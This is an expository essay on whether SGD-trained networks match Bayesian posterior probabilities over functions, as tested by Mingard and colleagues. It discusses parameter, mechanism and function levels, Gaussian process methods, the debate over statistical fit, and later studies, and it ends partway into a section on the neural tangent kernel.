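# What experiments on SGD as a Bayesian sampler say about a network's internal algorithm

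## Functions, mechanisms and parameters

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method for training neural networks, starts from random parameter values and changes them in small steps until the network gives the right answers on a set of examples. It is an open question how much SGD contributes to the answers a network gives on new inputs. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained the same networks between ten thousand and a million times and counted how often each set of answers on new inputs occurred. They compared these counts with an estimate of how often untrained networks with random parameters would give the same answers, among those that happen to fit the examples. The two frequencies were close for several kinds of network and dataset.

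The comparison is based on the networks' answers, and two networks can give the same answers using different internal algorithms. It is therefore unclear what the result implies about the algorithm inside a trained network.

### Parameters, training and the parameter-function map

A neural network consists of units in layers. Each unit in a hidden layer (one between input and output) multiplies the values from the layer below by weights, sums them, adds a constant called a bias and applies a fixed rule, the activation, to the total. A common activation is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. A parameter setting assigns a value to every parameter and can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter.

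Random initialisation draws each parameter from a simple distribution, usually a bell curve around zero. SGD takes a small batch of examples from the training set, S, calculates how a slight change in each parameter would alter the error on that batch, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. It then repeats this with the next batch, and so on. Researchers keep a second set of examples, the test set E, out of training and use it to measure generalisation, which is how well the network does on inputs outside S.

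Modern networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have many more parameters than training examples. A great many parameter settings then fit the training set S without error but disagree on other inputs. For a task with ten classes, 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, there are 10^60,000 ways to label all the images. Of these, 10^10,000 agree with the whole training set, and nearly all of those do about as well on the test images as random guessing. Networks may be capable of learning these bad solutions, since in a 2016 experiment they reached zero training error on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, even with random labels. Mingard and colleagues take their puzzle from this experiment, because with the correct labels SGD usually arrives at a solution that generalises well.

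Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, approached this puzzle through the map

M: Θ → F, θ ↦ f_θ

Here Θ is the set of parameter settings, F is the set of functions the network can express, and f_θ is the function it computes at the setting θ. A function in this sense specifies which output goes with each input, but not how the network computes that output. The map from θ to f_θ matters because SGD moves through Θ, while generalisation depends only on which function in F it reaches. Many settings give the same function, and some functions have vastly more settings than others.

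The prior P(f) is the probability that randomly drawn parameters express the function f. It equals the share of parameter space, weighted by the initialisation distribution, that maps to f, which theorists call the volume of f. The Bayesian posterior P_B(f|S) is the same probability among only those random draws that fit the training set S. Suppose a million draws include a thousand that fit S, and 300 of those express f. The prior probability of f is then about 0.0003 and its posterior probability about 0.3. The optimiser probability P_SGD(f|S) is the fraction of SGD runs from random starts that end at f with no error on S. Mingard and colleagues found that P_SGD(f|S) and P_B(f|S) are close.

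### Four levels of description

A network's mechanism is the internal algorithm by which it computes its function, including which intermediate quantities it forms and how it combines them. It is a level of description between the network's parameters and the function they express. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (Yanofsky, 2010) makes the same distinction for ordinary programming, arranging programs, algorithms and functions in three layers. Students asked to program mergesort will write different programs for the same algorithm. Quicksort is a different algorithm that computes the same function as mergesort, since both sort a list. Yanofsky proposes defining an algorithm as the set of all programs that implement it.

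In a neural network, the parameter setting takes the place of the program. The simplest example of two settings with the same mechanism is a swap of two hidden units. Swapping the units along with all their incoming and outgoing weights changes the parameters, but the network still computes the same quantities and combines them in the same way. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys this and other changes that preserve the function. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights also preserves it. A layer of n units can be reordered in n! ways, and *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the product of these factorials as the minimum number of equivalent settings for a network with several hidden layers. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a small test network with two hidden layers of 40 units each. By this count,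 almost every parameter setting of that network belongs to a family of more than 10^95 settings that differ only in the order of the units.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, split a mechanistic explanation into a *what* (the algorithm) and a *where* (the units that carry it out). They count the same algorithm in two places as two conflicting explanations. For the question about SGD, only the *what* matters, so a network keeps its mechanism when its units change places.

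The experiments add a last level, the list of a network's outputs on a fixed finite test set, which is better called a labelling than a function. Nobody can record a network's output on every possible image, so Mingard and colleagues identify a function by its outputs on the inputs in S and E. They study tasks with two classes and only keep networks with no error on S, which reduces each "function" to a string of zeros and ones, with one digit for each test input. They describe this as a coarse-graining of functions on the full input space. A popular post on the same research, *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions*, likewise counts 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions for a set of 100 images, where each function is a way of marking every image as even or odd.

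A parameter setting determines a mechanism, a mechanism determines a function on all inputs, and a function determines a labelling. Much information can be lost along the way, because different parameter settings can implement the same mechanism, different mechanisms can compute the same function, and different functions can produce the same labelling.

### Two networks for XOR

XOR (exclusive or) outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The inputs here are −1 for false and +1 for true, and the networks have two hidden threshold units, each of which outputs 1 when its total input is positive and 0 otherwise.

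In Route A, one hidden unit fires when x1 + x2 + 1 is positive, which computes OR on the four possible inputs. The other fires when x1 + x2 − 1 is positive, which computes AND. The output unit fires when the OR unit minus the AND unit exceeds 0.5, so the network computes "at least one, but not both".

In Route B, one hidden unit fires when x1 − x2 − 1 is positive, which on these inputs means that only x1 is true. The other fires when x2 − x1 − 1 is positive, meaning that only x2 is true. The output unit fires when the sum of their outputs exceeds 0.5.

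| Input (x1, x2) | A: OR unit | A: AND unit | A: output | B: only-x1 unit | B: only-x2 unit | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, +1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (+1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (+1, +1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output columns agree on every row, but the hidden columns don't, even if the units are reordered. On (+1, +1), both hidden units fire in Route A and neither fires in Route B. An intervention, which means setting an internal quantity to a chosen value and watching the output, also shows the difference. On that input, setting the AND unit to 0 makes Route A output 1, while setting either hidden unit of Route B to 0 leaves its output unchanged. XOR can be built in other ways too. Méloux and colleagues enumerated formulas made of AND, OR and negation, up to three levels deep, and found 56 that are equivalent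 to XOR.

Whether the two routes compute the same function depends on what counts as an input. If the only inputs are the four corner points, the routes compute the same function by different mechanisms. If the inputs can be any pair of real numbers, the functions differ too. Route A outputs 1 on a diagonal strip, where x1 + x2 is greater than −1 and at most 1, while Route B outputs 1 wherever x1 and x2 are more than 1 apart. At (0, 0), Route A gives 1 and Route B gives 0. An experiment that identified functions by their outputs on a test set of the four corners would count both networks as the same function.

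A person has to choose weights like these by hand because threshold units have a gradient of zero, which gives gradient descent no direction to move in, as *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) notes in its treatment of XOR. But something similar happens in networks that do learn. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two ReLU units on XOR, using gradient descent from random starts. They obtained six distinct solutions in two families, which solve the task with different functions over the input plane.

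### Two networks for a sum

Routes A and B give different outputs on some inputs outside the XOR table, so testing more inputs can show which mechanism a network uses. The next two networks give the same output on every input, so no such test can distinguish them. Each takes three real numbers and has two hidden units that output their weighted sums with no activation function.

Network L forms the hidden pair (x1 + x2, x3), and network R forms the pair (x1, x2 + x3). Each outputs the sum of its two hidden values, so both compute x1 + x2 + x3 on every real input, and no test set can distinguish them by their outputs.

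On the input (1, 2, 4), L and R both output 7. The hidden values are 3 and 4 in L, and 1 and 6 in R. Deleting one hidden unit, which means setting its value to zero, reduces the output to 4 or 3 in L and to 6 or 1 in R, depending on the unit. Even without knowing which unit is which, one can see that the two networks respond differently to deletion.

Mixing L's hidden units cannot turn it into R. Zhao and colleagues show that a linear network with one hidden layer computes the same function after any invertible mixing of its hidden units, provided that the output weights undo the mixing. L could, for instance, become a network with the hidden pair (x1 + x2 + x3, x1 + x2 − x3) and an output that uses only the first. But every unit made by mixing L's hidden pair gives x1 and x2 equal weight, because L has already added them together, whereas R has a unit that depends on x1 alone.

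It is harder to decide whether the mixed version of L still has L's mechanism. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) that no precise relation captures sameness of algorithms in general, and Yanofsky grants that the decision is partly subjective. L and R are easier to compare. L adds x1 to x2 before using x3, while R adds x2 to x3 before using x1, so their mechanisms are different if we define a mechanism by its intermediate quantities.

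### What "function" means in the claim

The word "function" can mean either a program or an input-output relation, which makes the levels easy to confuse. In an online forum discussion of the Oxford research, the opening post stated that most functions that fit a set of training data generalise badly. A reader objected that if one writes out every possible function as a code and groups the equivalent ones, simple functions take up more of the space, so in one sense most functions that fit the data generalise well. Another reader replied that grouping equivalent functions makes sense only if functions are programs, since two different programs can do the same job, whereas two input-output relations that agree on every input are the same relation. The first reader agreed that he had been thinking of programs, and the original poster confirmed that he had meant input-output relations.

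Both readers made a reasonable claim about what they were counting. If each input-output relation is counted once, those that generalise badly far outnumber the rest. If programs are counted instead, a simple relation may get a large share because many programs compute it. Random sampling of parameters is closer to counting programs, since each sampled setting comes with a mechanism. But the experiments record only the resulting labelling, so L and R would go into the same bin, as would Routes A and B on a test set of the four corners.

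The measured agreement between P_SGD(f|S) and P_B(f|S) does not by itself show whether SGD arrives at L, rather than R, as often as random sampling does. Among parameter settings that fit the same data, the two could arrive at the sum x1 + x2 + x3 equally often and still differ in how often they arrive at L.

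## How the probability of a function was measured

The experiments estimated P_SGD(f|S) by counting trained networks and P_B(f|S) by counting samples that stand in for random networks fitting the same data. The meaning of the agreement between the two estimates depends on what was counted and how the counts were compared.

### From definitions to counts

Mingard and colleagues define the prior as an integral over parameter space:

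P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] P_par(θ) dθ

Here M is the parameter-function map and P_par(θ) is the initialisation distribution. The term 1[M(θ) = f] equals 1 if the parameter setting θ expresses f and 0 otherwise, so the integral adds up the probability of every setting that expresses f.

The posterior follows from Bayes' rule:

P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S)

P(S|f) is 1 if f labels every example in S correctly and 0 otherwise. P(S) is the sum of P(f) over all functions that fit S. Because P(S) is the same for every f, if f and g both fit S and f has a thousand times the prior probability of g, then f also has a thousand times the posterior probability.

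The optimiser probability needs a longer formula, because the optimiser (SGD or one of its variants) moves the parameters before anyone looks at the function:

P_OPT(f|S) = ∫∫ 1[M(θ_end) = f] P_OPT(θ_end | θ_start, S) P̃_par(θ_start) dθ_start dθ_end

P̃_par is the distribution of starting points, which can differ slightly from P_par. The middle term is the probability that training on S takes a network from θ_start to θ_end. When the optimiser is plain SGD, the result is P_SGD(f|S).

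Training stops after the first epoch (one full pass through S) at which the network labels every training example correctly. The researchers discard any run that does not reach this point within a set number of steps. A network that stops here has only just entered the region of parameter space that fits S, whereas random sampling draws from the whole region. In some experiments, the researchers continue training for a fixed number of further epochs, which they call "overtraining".

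They then run the trained network on the test inputs and label each output 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The resulting string of zeros and ones is the labelling that the run counts towards. The researchers use the correct labels of the test images only afterwards, to work out how many errors each labelling contains.

Suppose the test set had three images and, of a thousand runs, 800 ended at the function 010, 150 at 011 and 50 at 110. The estimates of P_SGD(f|S) for these functions would be 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05.

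The equivalent for the posterior would be to count labellings among random networks that fit S. But a random network almost never labels 10,000 images correctly, so this would take infeasibly long. The researchers instead use a Gaussian process, the distribution over functions that random networks approach as their layers become very wide.

How the researchers use the Gaussian process depends on the loss, the quantity that training reduces. With mean-square error, the squared gap between the network's output and a target of −1 or +1, the Gaussian process gives an exact formula for the posterior over outputs at the test images. They draw samples from this posterior, turn the outputs into labels and count how often each labelling occurs, as they do for trained networks. The posterior conditions on how close the outputs come to the targets, which differs slightly from the right-or-wrong condition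 in the definition of P_B(f|S).

With cross-entropy, the more popular loss for classification, there is no exact formula, so the researchers estimate P(f) and P(S) with an approximation called expectation propagation and divide P(f) by P(S). They calculate the posterior probability only of labellings that the optimiser found, so the plot would miss a labelling with a high posterior probability that the optimiser never found. The mean-square-error experiments avoid this problem by sampling labellings independently from both the optimiser and the posterior.

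### A million networks on MNIST

The main experiment uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with even digits labelled 0 and odd digits labelled 1. There are 10,000 training images and 100 test images. The network is fully connected (each unit receives values from every unit in the layer below) and has two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units. Most settings are the defaults of the Keras library, including batches of 32 images and a learning rate (the size of each step) of 0.01. Mingard and colleagues trained a million of these networks with mean-square error and drew a million samples from the Gaussian process posterior.

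The same few tens of labellings of the test images account for 90% of the probability under both SGD and the Bayesian posterior. If all 2^100 possible labellings were equally likely, a million runs would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. For the labellings common enough to plot, the SGD and Bayesian probabilities typically differ by less than a factor of ten.

The two samples share 913 labellings, which account for 97.70% of SGD's probability and 99.96% of the posterior's. About 23,000 of the million SGD runs therefore ended at labellings that the posterior sample never produced, while only about 400 posterior samples had labellings that SGD never produced. SGD also does slightly worse on the test images, with a mean error of 1.88% against 1.61% for the posterior. This gap is about a quarter of an image per network, but with a million samples on each side it is far too large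 to be chance.

The researchers called a match within a factor of ten remarkable, though it would ordinarily be loose, because the posterior varies over such a wide range. Improbable labellings never turn up in a sample, so they had to construct them to measure that range. For error rates from 0% to 100%, they flipped that share of the correct labels at random and calculated the posterior probability of the result with expectation propagation. The probability fell by some 200 orders of magnitude as errors increased, and its logarithm fell nearly in a straight line.

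This steep fall has to outweigh the far greater number of bad labellings. More than half of all labellings have between 47 and 53 errors, and only about one in 10^25 has three errors or fewer, yet the average trained network makes fewer than two. For P_SGD(f|S), the same steep fall across the whole range is only a conjecture, because no feasible number of training runs would produce a labelling with 50 errors.

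They also measured how complex the constructed labellings were, using the critical sample ratio, which is the share of test inputs that have another input close by with a different label. The ratio is high when a network's decision boundary runs near many of the images. Labellings with a low ratio tended to have fewer errors and higher posterior probabilities. This fits the bias towards simple functions that Valle Pérez and colleagues had found in untrained networks.

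Networks misclassify some test images much more often than others, and errors on different images are close to independent. The probability of a labelling is therefore roughly a product of 100 factors, one for each image. If SGD and the posterior agree on how hard each image is, they will also agree on the probabilities of the labellings, so the 913 shared labellings provide far fewer than 913 separate confirmations. Agreement on the difficulty of individual images is still a substantive result, but it is a simpler one than the plot suggests.

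### Other data and other networks

The researchers repeated the comparison on three more datasets. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, which they divided into two groups, one of T-shirts, coats, pullovers, shirts and bags and the other of trousers, dresses, sandals, trainers and ankle boots. IMDb contains film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. Ionosphere is a small set of measurements of the upper atmosphere, with 34 features per example.

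They also varied the type of network. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across a whole image. Max-pooling, an addition to convolutional networks, keeps only the strongest response in each small patch. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time while keeping a running memory. Adam and Adagrad are variants of SGD that adapt the step size for each parameter.

| Data | Network | Training / test inputs | Optimiser and loss | Mean error, trained networks | Mean error, posterior samples |
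|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | fully connected, 2 × 1,024 | 10,000 / 100 | SGD, mean-square error | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| MNIST | same | 10,000 / 100 | Adagrad with 64 extra epochs, mean-square error | 1.53% | 1.61% |
| MNIST | same | 10,000 / 100 | Adagrad with 64 extra epochs, cross-entropy | 2.63% | not sampled |
| Fashion-MNIST | fully connected, 2 × 1,024 | 10,000 / 100 | Adam, cross-entropy | 2.11% | not sampled |
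| Fashion-MNIST | convolutional | 10,000 / 100 | Adam, cross-entropy | 2.25% | not sampled |
| Fashion-MNIST | convolutional with max-pooling | 10,000 / 100 | Adam, cross-entropy | 1.96% | not sampled |
| IMDb | LSTM | 45,000 / 50 | Adam, cross-entropy | 4.28% | not sampled |
| Ionosphere | fully connected, 3 × 256 | 301 / 50 | Adam, mean-square error | 4.59% | 5.41% |

The two probabilities rise together in all these experiments, but more closely in some than in others. The researchers call the correlation strong on Fashion-MNIST, "reasonable" on IMDb and "fairly good" on Ionosphere. Points scatter more in the cross-entropy plots than in the mean-square-error plots. The researchers suspect that the expectation propagation step causes the extra scatter, because a Fashion-MNIST run with mean-square error followed the line of equality more closely.

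For IMDb, the researchers removed the most common words from the reviews, halved the test set and used 45,000 training examples, because otherwise no labelling would have come up often enough to count. They trained only about 10,000 networks on this dataset, so the lowest frequency they could record was one in 10,000.

Adding max-pooling lowered the error from 2.25% to 1.96%. Much of the gain came from the most probable labelling with a single error, which became more likely both among networks trained with Adam and under the posterior. The two probabilities rose together even though the posterior side involved no training. This comparison is more informative than another correlation would be, because it changes the architecture.

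As the number of MNIST training images grew from 1,000 to 20,000, the SGD and Bayesian probabilities became much more closely correlated. The probabilities of the best labellings rose by several orders of magnitude, and fewer labellings accounted for 90% of the total probability. Other test sets drawn from MNIST gave similar agreement.

### What the choice of optimiser changes

P_B(f|S) does not depend on batch size, learning rate or stopping point, because random sampling has none of these. When an experimenter changes one of them, any change in P_OPT(f|S) is therefore an effect of the optimiser.

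Mingard and colleagues trained the MNIST network using Adam and cross-entropy loss with three batch sizes. The mean error was 1.13% with batches of 32, 2.20% with 128 and 2.67% with 512. Raising the learning rate fourfold at the largest batch size reduced the error to 2.14%, and the probabilities of the most common labellings then closely resembled those for batches of 128. With mean-square error loss, larger batches instead gave lower error, because SGD concentrated on a few labellings that already had high probability and few errors.

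The distribution over labellings also depended on the variant of SGD. Adam's distribution was similar to Adagrad's, and RMSprop's was similar to Adadelta's, but the two pairs differed noticeably. Adam with batches of 32 resembled RMSprop with batches of 128. All four still correlated well with P_B(f|S), and the correlation held for learning rates from 0.01 to 8 times the default.

How much these effects matter depends on the question. The researchers separate the question of why overparameterised networks generalise at all from the question of how to make a network that already generalises do somewhat better. Their claim that SGD plays a minor role is about the first question. Random guessing on these two-class tasks would give 50% error, and changing the batch size moves the error between about 1% and 3%. That is a large relative difference for an engineer trying to improve a network, but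 it is small compared with the drop from 50% that the first question is about.

### Training on partly random labels

In one experiment, there was little agreement between the trained networks and the posterior samples. The researchers replaced 20% of the MNIST training labels with random ones, trained the same fully connected network to zero error on the corrupted set with mean-square error, and recorded the labels given to 50 test images. The posterior samples had a mean error of 5.80% (about three images) and the trained networks 13.4% (nearly seven).

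The labellings that appeared in both samples accounted for 99.3% of the posterior's probability but only 24.3% of the optimiser's. The optimiser therefore found almost all the labellings that are likely under the posterior, but about three quarters of its runs ended at labellings that never appeared in the posterior sample. In describing this experiment, the paper names the optimiser as SGD in one place and Adam in another, so it is unclear which one produced the figures.

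Mingard and his co-authors attribute the result to the strength of the bias in the posterior. They argue that more training runs should reach a function with a vastly larger volume, but only while differences in volume are big enough to outweigh everything else that influences where training ends. They calculated that corrupting the labels flattens the posterior, so that its bias towards low-error labellings no longer outweighs the large number of high-error ones.

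The explanation is plausible, but it only partly fits the results of this run. If the posterior had spread over a huge number of labellings, two independent samples would have had little in common, and the shared labellings could not have carried 99.3% of its probability. The flattening appeared in a calculation for cross-entropy on 100 test images, whereas the comparison with trained networks used mean-square error on 50 test images. The mean-square-error posterior was still concentrated on labellings that the optimiser also found, but the optimiser produced other labellings most of the time.

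With clean labels, the two probabilities could match because SGD behaves like a random sampler in general, or because the task is so strongly biased that many different procedures would find the same few labellings. The run with corrupted labels is evidence against the first explanation. It also shows that reaching zero training error does not by itself make the two probabilities agree.

### The dispute over the fit

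*Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*, a 2020 forum post by one of the researchers, presented the work to people interested in AI safety. A reader replied that many of the plots show a large divergence from equality and that there was no statistical measure of fit. Judging by eye, the reader thought the relation was strong enough to show that the untrained network contributes a bias, but not to rule out a bias from SGD as well. To rule that out, the researchers would have to show that little bias remains after accounting for the part the posterior explains. The reader already found the claim plausible but thought the analysis needed to support it was missing.

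After hearing from Mingard and reading the full paper, the same reader came round to the main claim on the basis of a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that aims only at the right order of magnitude. It has three steps:

1. Labellings with a posterior probability above about 10^−10 typically have an error of around 5%.
2. SGD typically ends at labellings above that threshold, and more often at the more probable ones.
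3. If the posterior explained everything and SGD added nothing, trained networks should therefore have an error of around 5%, and the errors in the plots are indeed of that order.

The reader concluded that this was fairly strong evidence that the posterior is the main factor, though it could not rule out a small contribution from SGD.

The estimate only partly answers the original objection. Because it compares average errors, it would be the same if SGD's probabilities were shuffled among the low-error labellings. It supports the claim that SGD lands in the small set of labellings that the posterior favours, but it does not test whether SGD gives each of them about the same probability as the posterior does, as P_SGD(f|S) ≈ P_B(f|S) asserts.

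The published figures give a lower bound on the total variation distance between SGD and the posterior. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes, and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the main MNIST experiment, the two distributions give the 913 shared labellings total probabilities of 97.70% and 99.96%, so the distance is at least 0.02. In the run with corrupted labels, the figures are 24.3% and 99.3%, so the distance is at least 0.75. Disagreements among the shared labellings could make either distance larger. Chance would explain little of any such disagreement among the frequent labellings. A labelling that turns up about a thousand times in a million runs has a sampling error of roughly 3%, so a gap of a factor of two or three would reflect a real difference between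 SGD and the posterior.

Mingard's summary for general readers, *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian*, attributes some of the scatter to the approximation used with cross-entropy. It argues that the rest is not strong evidence against the main claim, because the optimisers never find labellings with low posterior probability. SGD would need a very strong bias of its own to overcome differences of 200 orders of magnitude, and the plots show no sign of one. This is a good argument that SGD avoids improbable labellings, but like the Fermi estimate, it leaves room for differences of a factor of several among the labellings that SGD does reach.

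In the forum discussion, one of the researchers agreed with the reader's conclusion and added that SGD definitely contributes to the bias, through factors such as training time, step size and batch size, but that its contribution seems small next to that of the parameter-function map. The paper likewise says that the two probabilities agree "to first order" and on a logarithmic scale, but differ measurably at second order.

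### What the researchers claimed

Mingard and colleagues argue that the bias that lets an overparameterised network generalise is already present in the parameter-function map before training, and that SGD mostly preserves it. In support, they cite earlier work in which plain gradient descent generalises nearly as well as SGD when it converges. Plain gradient descent uses the whole training set at each step, so it has none of SGD's randomness. If the optimiser were the source of the bias, the bias would already have to be present in plain gradient descent.

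They also say where the claim might fail. Most of their tasks were image classification with low error, and they expect that the optimiser might matter more where errors are larger. They mainly used one fixed training set and one fixed test set. They also thought the agreement with SGD might fade in deep networks with certain activations, such as tanh, and large initial weights, but had not yet tested this. Yang and Salman had reported in 2019 that the bias towards simple functions fades in such networks.

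In all three definitions, the term 1[M(θ) = f] treats every parameter setting that expresses f alike, regardless of how the network computes f. The researchers obtained their probabilities without inspecting any hidden units, which their question did not require.

A review posted under the forum post called the work the most important on understanding neural networks at the time. It said the data show that the optimised parameter values are "sampled roughly in proportion to their density in the prior". This claim goes further than the result, because the experiments recorded only labellings, not parameter values.

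*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) formulates a strong hypothesis that training samples from the Bayesian posterior over parameters, so that the probability density of ending at a setting θ depends only on the prior and the loss at θ. The paper describes this hypothesis as likely false for real networks, partly because such a process can need a very long run before its distribution settles, and partly because SGD departs from the posterior on small scales in parameter space. It retains a looser view in which the architecture makes simple functions abundant and the optimiser selects reasonably fairly among low-loss parameters.

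### Later comparisons

Work from 2024 to 2026 has mostly tested related claims with other designs, rather than repeating the count of labellings on MNIST. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) does not use a Gaussian process. It draws random networks, keeps only those with no training error and compares them with networks trained by SGD for 60 epochs with batches of two. The share of random networks kept directly estimates P(S), the probability of fitting the training set.

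This method relies on guessing, so it is practical only for small training sets. A function chosen at random fits n two-class examples with probability 1/2^n, which is about one in a thousand for ten examples and one in 10^3010 for 10,000. Random networks fit structured data more often than random functions do, but not often enough to remove this limit. The method therefore gives true samples from the posterior, but only in a setting far smaller than the MNIST experiment.

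Several theoretical results concern only networks drawn at random from the posterior, that is, from those that fit the data. According to *Deep lifts* (2026), Buzaglo and colleagues showed in 2024 that such networks generalise when the data contain no noise and a network of the same kind could have produced the labels. Harel and colleagues extended the analysis to noisy two-class data that year, but only for networks with binary weights. *Deep lifts* addresses deep networks with continuous weights and noisy labels. These results support the claim that good generalisation needs no special optimiser, but they do not establish that SGD ends at each function as often as random sampling does.

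*Almost Bayesian* (2025) does compare the two distributions directly, on a much smaller problem. It trains many identical fully connected networks with SGD on "moons", an artificial dataset of points in two crescents. It approximates the posterior with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a variant of SGD with added noise that makes it behave more like a sampler. It then clusters the solutions and compares the probability each method gives to each cluster. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. The two agreed almost entirely after tempering, which rescales SGD's distribution using a single number. The study chose that number by checking how well the observed SGD distribution matched the one its theory predicts. Agreement after such an adjustment is a weaker result than the one reported for MNIST, where Mingard and his co-authors compared the raw frequencies.

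## Gaussian processes and small random networks as stand-ins for the posterior

Random networks that fit all 10,000 MNIST training images are too rare to find by sampling, but the posterior's error rates give a rough estimate of how rare they are. A random network fits all the images only if it classifies each one correctly in turn. Among the networks that fit every image so far, the share that fail on the next one is the posterior's error rate for a training set of that size. This rate was 1.61% after all 10,000 images, and it is higher for smaller training sets. Even if it were 1.61% for every image, the chance of fitting them all would be 0.9839^10,000, or about one in 10^70. A computer testing a billion networks a second would need about 10^54 years to find one.

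Researchers have avoided this problem in two ways. Mingard and colleagues replaced the finite network with an infinitely wide one, whose posterior has a formula. Others kept finite networks but used training sets small enough for random sampling to work.

### The infinitely wide network

When a network with random weights processes an image, each unit in the second hidden layer receives a sum of contributions from all the units in the first, each with its own random weight. With very many contributions, this sum follows a bell curve. For two images, the unit's two sums follow a joint bell curve, which is determined by how large the sums tend to be and how strongly they vary together. The kernel K(x, x′) gives these numbers for every pair of images. A high value for two different images means random networks tend to give them similar outputs.

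Radford Neal proved in 1994 that a random network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as the layer widens, and later work extended this to deep and convolutional networks. The calculation of the kernel goes up the network one layer at a time. It starts from the pixels:

K₁(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² (x · x′) / d

Here d is the number of pixels, x · x′ is the sum of the products of matching pixels, and σ_w² and σ_b² set the spread of the random weights and biases. Each further layer uses the kernel of the layer below:

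K_{l+1}(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(v)]

Here φ is the activation function, and u and v are the total inputs to a unit in layer l for the two images. They have a joint Gaussian distribution with variances K_l(x, x) and K_l(x′, x′) and covariance K_l(x, x′). E is the average over that distribution, and this average has an exact formula for ReLU units.

Similarity is scaled here so that every image has a similarity of 1 with itself. In a network without biases, two equally bright images with no lit pixels in common have a similarity of 0 at the pixels, 0.32 after the first hidden layer and 0.49 after the second.

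With the final kernel K, the posterior over the outputs at the test images E, given the training images S and their targets y, is a bell curve with

mean = K(E, S) [K(S, S) + σ²I]⁻¹ y

covariance = K(E, E) − K(E, S) [K(S, S) + σ²I]⁻¹ K(S, E)

K(E, S) is the table of similarities between test and training images, and I is the identity matrix. The number σ² determines how closely the outputs must match the targets. Mingard and colleagues set it to 0.002 to imitate SGD reaching a small loss.

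Suppose the training set is a single image with the target +1. A test image with a similarity of 0.49 to it has a mean output of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 0.87, so about 71% of samples give it the label 1. At a similarity of 0.95, about 99.9% do. The real calculation uses 10,000 training images at once and produces 100 correlated outputs per sample. It never samples a network, so each sample from this posterior is a list of outputs, with no hidden units to examine.

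### Where expectation propagation enters

The formula works because the condition on the training images, that outputs lie near −1 or +1, is a bell curve. With cross-entropy, the condition is that 10,000 outputs have the correct signs, and no formula gives the probability of that. Expectation propagation replaces each sign condition with a bell curve and adjusts these curves one at a time until they are consistent with one another.

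The method tends to underestimate probabilities, so Mingard and colleagues multiplied its estimates by a constant that made them sum to 1. The constant was 3.59 for the fully connected network on MNIST, 97 for the Ionosphere data and about 115,000 for the LSTM on film reviews. In the LSTM comparison with cross-entropy, therefore, the fact that the two probabilities rise together is evidence, but their closeness to the line of equality comes mostly from the constant. A smaller check on the same reviews with mean-square error needed no constant. The labellings found by both methods accounted for 54.1% of the posterior's probability and 77.0% of the optimiser's, but the researchers trained too few networks (2,200) for these figures to be firm.

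### No feature learning in the limit

The kernel depends on the architecture and the spread of the initial weights but not on the training labels, so the posterior for MNIST digits has the same kernel as the posterior for the same images with shuffled labels. In this limit, the hidden layers are the same whatever the network has to learn. Each hidden-layer similarity is an average over infinitely many units, and fitting the data requires only a vanishingly small change in each unit, so the average does not change. The network learns only by changing how the output combines a fixed set of random features.

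In the XOR example, Routes A and B use four kinds of unit between them. A random layer of infinite width contains units close to all four, in proportions that initialisation fixes and training data cannot change, so nothing in such a network corresponds to taking one route over the other.

The match on MNIST provides little evidence about mechanism, whether or not the trained networks learned features. If they did, their hidden layers differed from those of the Gaussian process even though the probabilities of the labellings mostly agreed to within a factor of ten, so agreement in function probabilities would not imply similar internals. If they did not learn features, their internals may well have resembled those of the infinite network, but only because the hidden layers in both were close to random. There would then be little mechanism to distinguish, and the result would be hard to extend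 to networks that build new intermediate quantities during training.

Mingard and colleagues did not report how far the hidden layers moved, so it is unclear which case applies. They chose layers that were wide relative to the input to stay near the infinite-width limit, which makes the Gaussian process a better approximation but also makes feature learning less likely. They cite a 2017 proof that, for linear regression models, gradient descent from a Gaussian random start samples exactly from the posterior. A very wide network trains almost like a linear model, so if the hidden layers barely moved, a close match is roughly what theory predicts. The answer is less clear for their convolutional networks, whose first layer had only 32 filters. Some of the networks may have learned features slightly, so both cases may apply in part.

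The problem comes from this particular limit, not Bayesian networks in general. Conditioning a finite-width network on fitting the data does change the distribution of its hidden units. Infinite networks can also learn features if the output weights shrink fast enough with width, because the hidden units then have to change for the output to reach its targets. Comparing SGD with such a posterior would at least involve two procedures that both select features. Mingard and colleagues mention a result that suggests caution. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues used Monte Carlo sampling on finite Bayesian networks and found larger differences from SGD than the Gaussian process studies had.

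### The neural tangent kernel

There is also a theory of training in the infinite limit, and it makes a useful third comparison. A small step of gradient descent on one image changes the output for every other image. The neural tangent kernel records how much:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(x) · ∇_θ f(x′)

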